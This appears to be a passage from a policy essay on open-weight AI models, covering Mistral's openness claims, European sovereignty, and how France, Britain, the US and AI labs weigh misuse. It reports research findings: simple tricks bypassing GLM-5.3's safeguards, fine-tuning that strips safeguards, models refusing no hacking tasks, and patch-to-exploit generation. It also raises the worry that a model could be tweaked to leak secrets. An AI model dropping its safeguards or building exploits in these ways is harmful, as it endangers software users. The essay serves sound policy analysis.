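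The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded academic project that scores models on openness, has been harsher. When Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) accused it on the index's site of "open-washing", or presenting open weights as open source. He argued that without documented data nobody can properly evaluate a model or test whether it complies with the law, and that Mistral takes attention from more open projects such as Apertus. He found Mistral's conduct especially jarring because it had just signed a letter championing open data as a European value. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists Large 3 with an open-source licence but no training code or data sheet.

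A company that only fears losing access to a model doesn't need its training data, but Mistral makes a second argument that depends on that data. Stock told Nolan that a developer could tweak a model to leak a company's secrets, and questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese models. Such tampering is very hard to detect from the weights alone, whether the model is French or Chinese. Mistral says Large 4 has a "clear lineage", but customers can't verify this without the training data.

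### How far behind is Mistral?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Mistral is close to the leading open models in programming and further behind in other areas. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, about level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated Large 4's preview version roughly equal to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but found that it cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar intelligence. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, called the finished model "Big, Open and Mid-Pack". Mistral based its claim to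 lead open models in coding on comparisons with Moonshot's older Kimi K3, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro six days later.

This is a good result for a company that trained its model on a 10-megawatt cluster, which Stock called a fraction of what competitors use, but a mixed one for French policy. A French ministry can now download a strong European model and keep it, but whoever wants the best open model still has to get it from China. It is also hard to say how much the state contributed. Money and customers probably mattered more than any declaration about openness, and both O and Mensch told the inquiry that Europe had too little money or was too slow to provide customers.

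### Fouju, and where the state parts from Verdier

The state's approach differs most from Verdier's on size. At Fouju, south-east of Paris, developers plan a data-centre campus that would draw 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The local deputy, Arnaud Saint-Martin, said at Mensch's hearing that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX had put in 35 billion euros and that Nvidia was a partner. He asked how this fitted with digital sovereignty.

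Mensch answered that Mistral's part was "very minor". Mistral holds a tiny stake and will use some of the capacity, while the giant cloud companies will use another share. He said Europe lacked pension funds able to invest on this scale, and that foreign money was acceptable if France kept control. The public investment bank Bpifrance has a seat on the board.

He said electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of producing an AI system's output, so if Europe supplies only the power, 90% of the value goes elsewhere. This weakness in the arrangement would apply to any part of Fouju that ends up serving American cloud companies.

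Verdier's principles suggest asking whether tenants of such a site could change suppliers and who else could get access to the power, though they don't rule the site out. Mistral's flagship model, which has a trillion parameters, is also part of the race to build larger models that he wants Europe to leave.

O and Verdier proposed nearly opposite goals to the same inquiry. O wants European companies worth hundreds of billions, because he thinks only they could afford to challenge the American ones. Verdier, who distrusts even a French monopoly, would rather have a hundred competing suppliers. If Mistral did become dominant, its licences would affect how easily customers could change suppliers. A bank could keep using Small 4 and hire another company to run it, but would need Mistral's agreement to do the same with Medium 3.5.

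## How France, Britain, the United States and the labs weigh misuse

People who want limits on releasing model weights start from the fact that a developer cannot take back a downloaded model, whether a bank or a criminal has it. In 2026 they gained much better evidence for their case, most of it about hacking.

### The case for limits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how people defeat the safeguards on an open-weight model, such as by training it further on harmful examples. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, so the worry is a few determined people. Hosting sites can take a dangerous model down, which stops many casual users but not the determined ones. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

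Attackers can bypass the safeguards of some recent models with little effort. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected models.

They published this on the site of Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others have found similar weaknesses in Chinese open models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model,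 a set of hacking tasks and risky biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that one such model, GLM-5.3, could use a published Firefox fix to find the flaw it repaired, then build a web page that exploited the flaw. Mozilla publishes its corrected code some time before the update reaches users. An attacker could have read the files and stolen the passwords of anyone who loaded the page. The method worked on six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

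Biological misuse could be worse than attacks on software, because defence is slower. A software company can often release a fix within days or weeks. Dario Amodei warned in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026 that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. The evidence for this risk is thinner. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, but producing a pathogen takes much more than good advice about an experiment.

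### Outside scrutiny and marginal risk

Just before the Paris summit of February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, shared a panel with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Fu argued that building on open source was the most effective way to prevent harm, because more people could detect and solve problems. Bengio replied that it also left the technology open to criminals, though he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

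Fu's argument works better for ordinary software than for model weights. When someone finds a security flaw in a free program, the maintainers fix it and users have good reason to install the fix. But if a model's flaw is that it helps people break into computers, the people who want to do that will keep the flawed version.

The technology industry defended openness more broadly in Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and many others signed it. Mistral, a French company, was an odd signatory, since the letter promises to advance "American sovereignty". The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. Hugging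 Face's switch to a Z.ai model during the July break-in illustrates the first point. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Defenders of open weights also say that models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm that releasing them makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This is fair, since a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if library books already do. Closed models aren't fully safe either. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

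Uren (2026) similarly argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that there is less point in restricting who may use Anthropic's closed model Mythos if free models can do nearly as much.

Bengio and colleagues point out that each release can add a small risk that looks acceptable while the total risk grows a great deal. People also judge each new open model against "existing tools," which include the open models released before it.

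The two sides disagree most about timing. The July letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a hosted service, which its owner can repair or shut down after the first serious incident. Developers can't recall model weights once they have released them, so protections introduced after harm has been demonstrated may come too late.

So far the public record gives some support to the defenders of openness. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. The evidence is weak, though, because a month is short, victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and the developer has no logs when attackers run the model on their own machines.

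### What the Kimi and Epoch figures measure

Moonshot provides a rare measurement of how much a developer can reduce a model's hacking ability before release. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and also tested a version trained without those cuts. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. These figures come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

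The drop of 9.5 points is a reasonable estimate of what the cuts achieved on this test. They doubled the share of tasks that the model failed. But the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, about five times the drop. Much of the skill needed to break software is probably also needed to write it, so a developer can't remove it without ruining a programming model.

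The test doesn't show how many real attacks would succeed or how easily someone could train the missing skill back in. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material before training made models ten times more resistant to such retraining than adding defences afterwards, though the removal may also damage useful abilities.

Marginal risk depends on what people can already download. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's competing open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. At least on this test, Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore added little hacking ability, and even the uncut version would have added only about five points. A developer could use that reasoning to justify matching or slightly exceeding the most dangerous model already available, though Moonshot, to its credit, stayed below that level.

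On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

This figure suggests roughly how long defenders have to prepare. Fasano and colleagues recount that Anthropic used a similar period to give early access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a gap in months doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. If closed models became dangerous in April, a model half a year behind them would become dangerous in October. Epoch also published its figure a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

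In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. AISI and Epoch used different tests and models, so their estimates don't show that the gap then widened. The gap also varied across AISI's own tests. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

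Averages can also mislead, because an attacker may need only one success. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of that attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The lack of active defenders on the network makes the result less alarming, but attempts are cheap. AISI estimated a full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46.

### What the laboratories want

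In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could at hacking challenges and at biology tasks related to creating threats. The retrained versions stayed below the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability. The researchers also compared them with other open models and found that the release might slightly raise the biological capability available to the public.

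OpenAI's test is the right kind because it measures the model a criminal could make rather than the version the company publishes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) expressed hope that OpenAI would set a precedent for testing open models this way. The test could not show what a better-funded attacker might do, or what people might do with the same weights once retraining methods improve.

OpenAI's present position is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported on 22 July 2026 that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Yet OpenAI is listed as a signatory of the industry letter dated two days later. A spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI has not explained how that framework would work. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration,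 was among the critics who said closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be worldwide and include China.

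Such a rule would apply equally to open and closed models, but it might affect them differently. A tester has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards from downloadable weights, so the same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Amodei's proposal could well keep the most capable models closed without banning open ones.

### Three governments

France, Britain and the United States all test AI models and have no general ban on publishing weights, but they differ in what they fear most.

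| Country | Main concerns | Who tests models | Policy on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Dependence on foreign suppliers and concentrated power | INESIA | Promotes them, within EU law |
| Britain | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and national security | AISI | Accepts them, but warns defenders to prepare |
| United States | Losing its lead to China, and increasingly cyberattacks | CAISI | Promotes American ones and is considering limits on Chinese ones |

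Britain built its approach around severe risks. It hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and founded the institute that became AISI. AISI says open-weight models have benefits, including for its own safety research, but describes releasing a model with dangerous capabilities as an irreversible risk. Britain's practical advice is mostly for those who might be attacked. Its cybersecurity centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI for defence.

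Fifteen months later, the Paris summit produced a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, among other things, and for countries to avoid market concentration. About 60 countries signed, including China and India. Britain and the United States refused, for different reasons.

The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

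The United States objected for the opposite reason, though neither refusal was a judgment on open weights. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also suggested that governments should check who benefits when large established companies ask for safety rules. Bouverot's commission had voiced the same suspicion in France a year earlier, so the French and American positions were closer on this point than the missing American signature suggests.

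In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. Kimi K3 complicated that policy a year later. Axios reported that the administration had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the United States had no detailed standards at that point.

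The US government can act quickly against closed models, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. That worked because Anthropic still controlled the weights. A similar order could stop American companies from using GLM-5.3, but could not take it away from a criminal gang.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report, covered by The Record, on Chinese open models. They found that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, the latter a signatory of the July letter. The chairmen called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

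This is mostly a worry about dependence, and a French official could have written much of it with the countries changed. It does little about misuse. Amodei had made the same point about a broader ban in July, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

### Where France shares the safety agenda

France takes severe risks more seriously than its campaign for openness might suggest. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and in January 2025 it set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which coordinates existing bodies such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and Inria. France also has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, and Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, works at Inria.

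European law also gives it a stronger tool than its speeches imply. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open-weight model, the power to restrict is far more useful than the power to recall, but only if the Commission uses it before the weights are released.

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools, such as the spyware that companies sell to governments. Supporting states agreed on a voluntary code of practice in Paris in April 2025. The process focuses on a market in which governments can license sellers, refuse to buy from them or sanction them. This approach is poorly suited to a free model that writes working exploits, since there may be no sale to control and the developer may never learn who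 is using the model.

Verdier's view of AI safety is mixed. He has criticised international safety talks for neglecting existing harms from AI, such as discrimination. But in June 2025, while chairing the session on AI and poorer countries, he said that the first summit had been devoted to risk "and that was right", according to the IGF transcript. The transcript's captions drop a word before "risk". He then said the Paris summit had added innovation, governance and the environment. In 2026 he listed the spread of cyber intrusion tools among his fears.

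Verdier did not connect the remark about the first summit to open weights, and the G7 declaration adopted under France's presidency did not settle that question either. After GLM-5.3, anyone who worries about the spread of hacking tools and also favours open technology has to decide what to do about an open model that can be used for hacking. Verdier's principles give good reasons to publish models that hospitals, schools and small firms can use, and his fear of intrusion tools is a reason to test the strongest models' hacking abilities before anyone publishes them.
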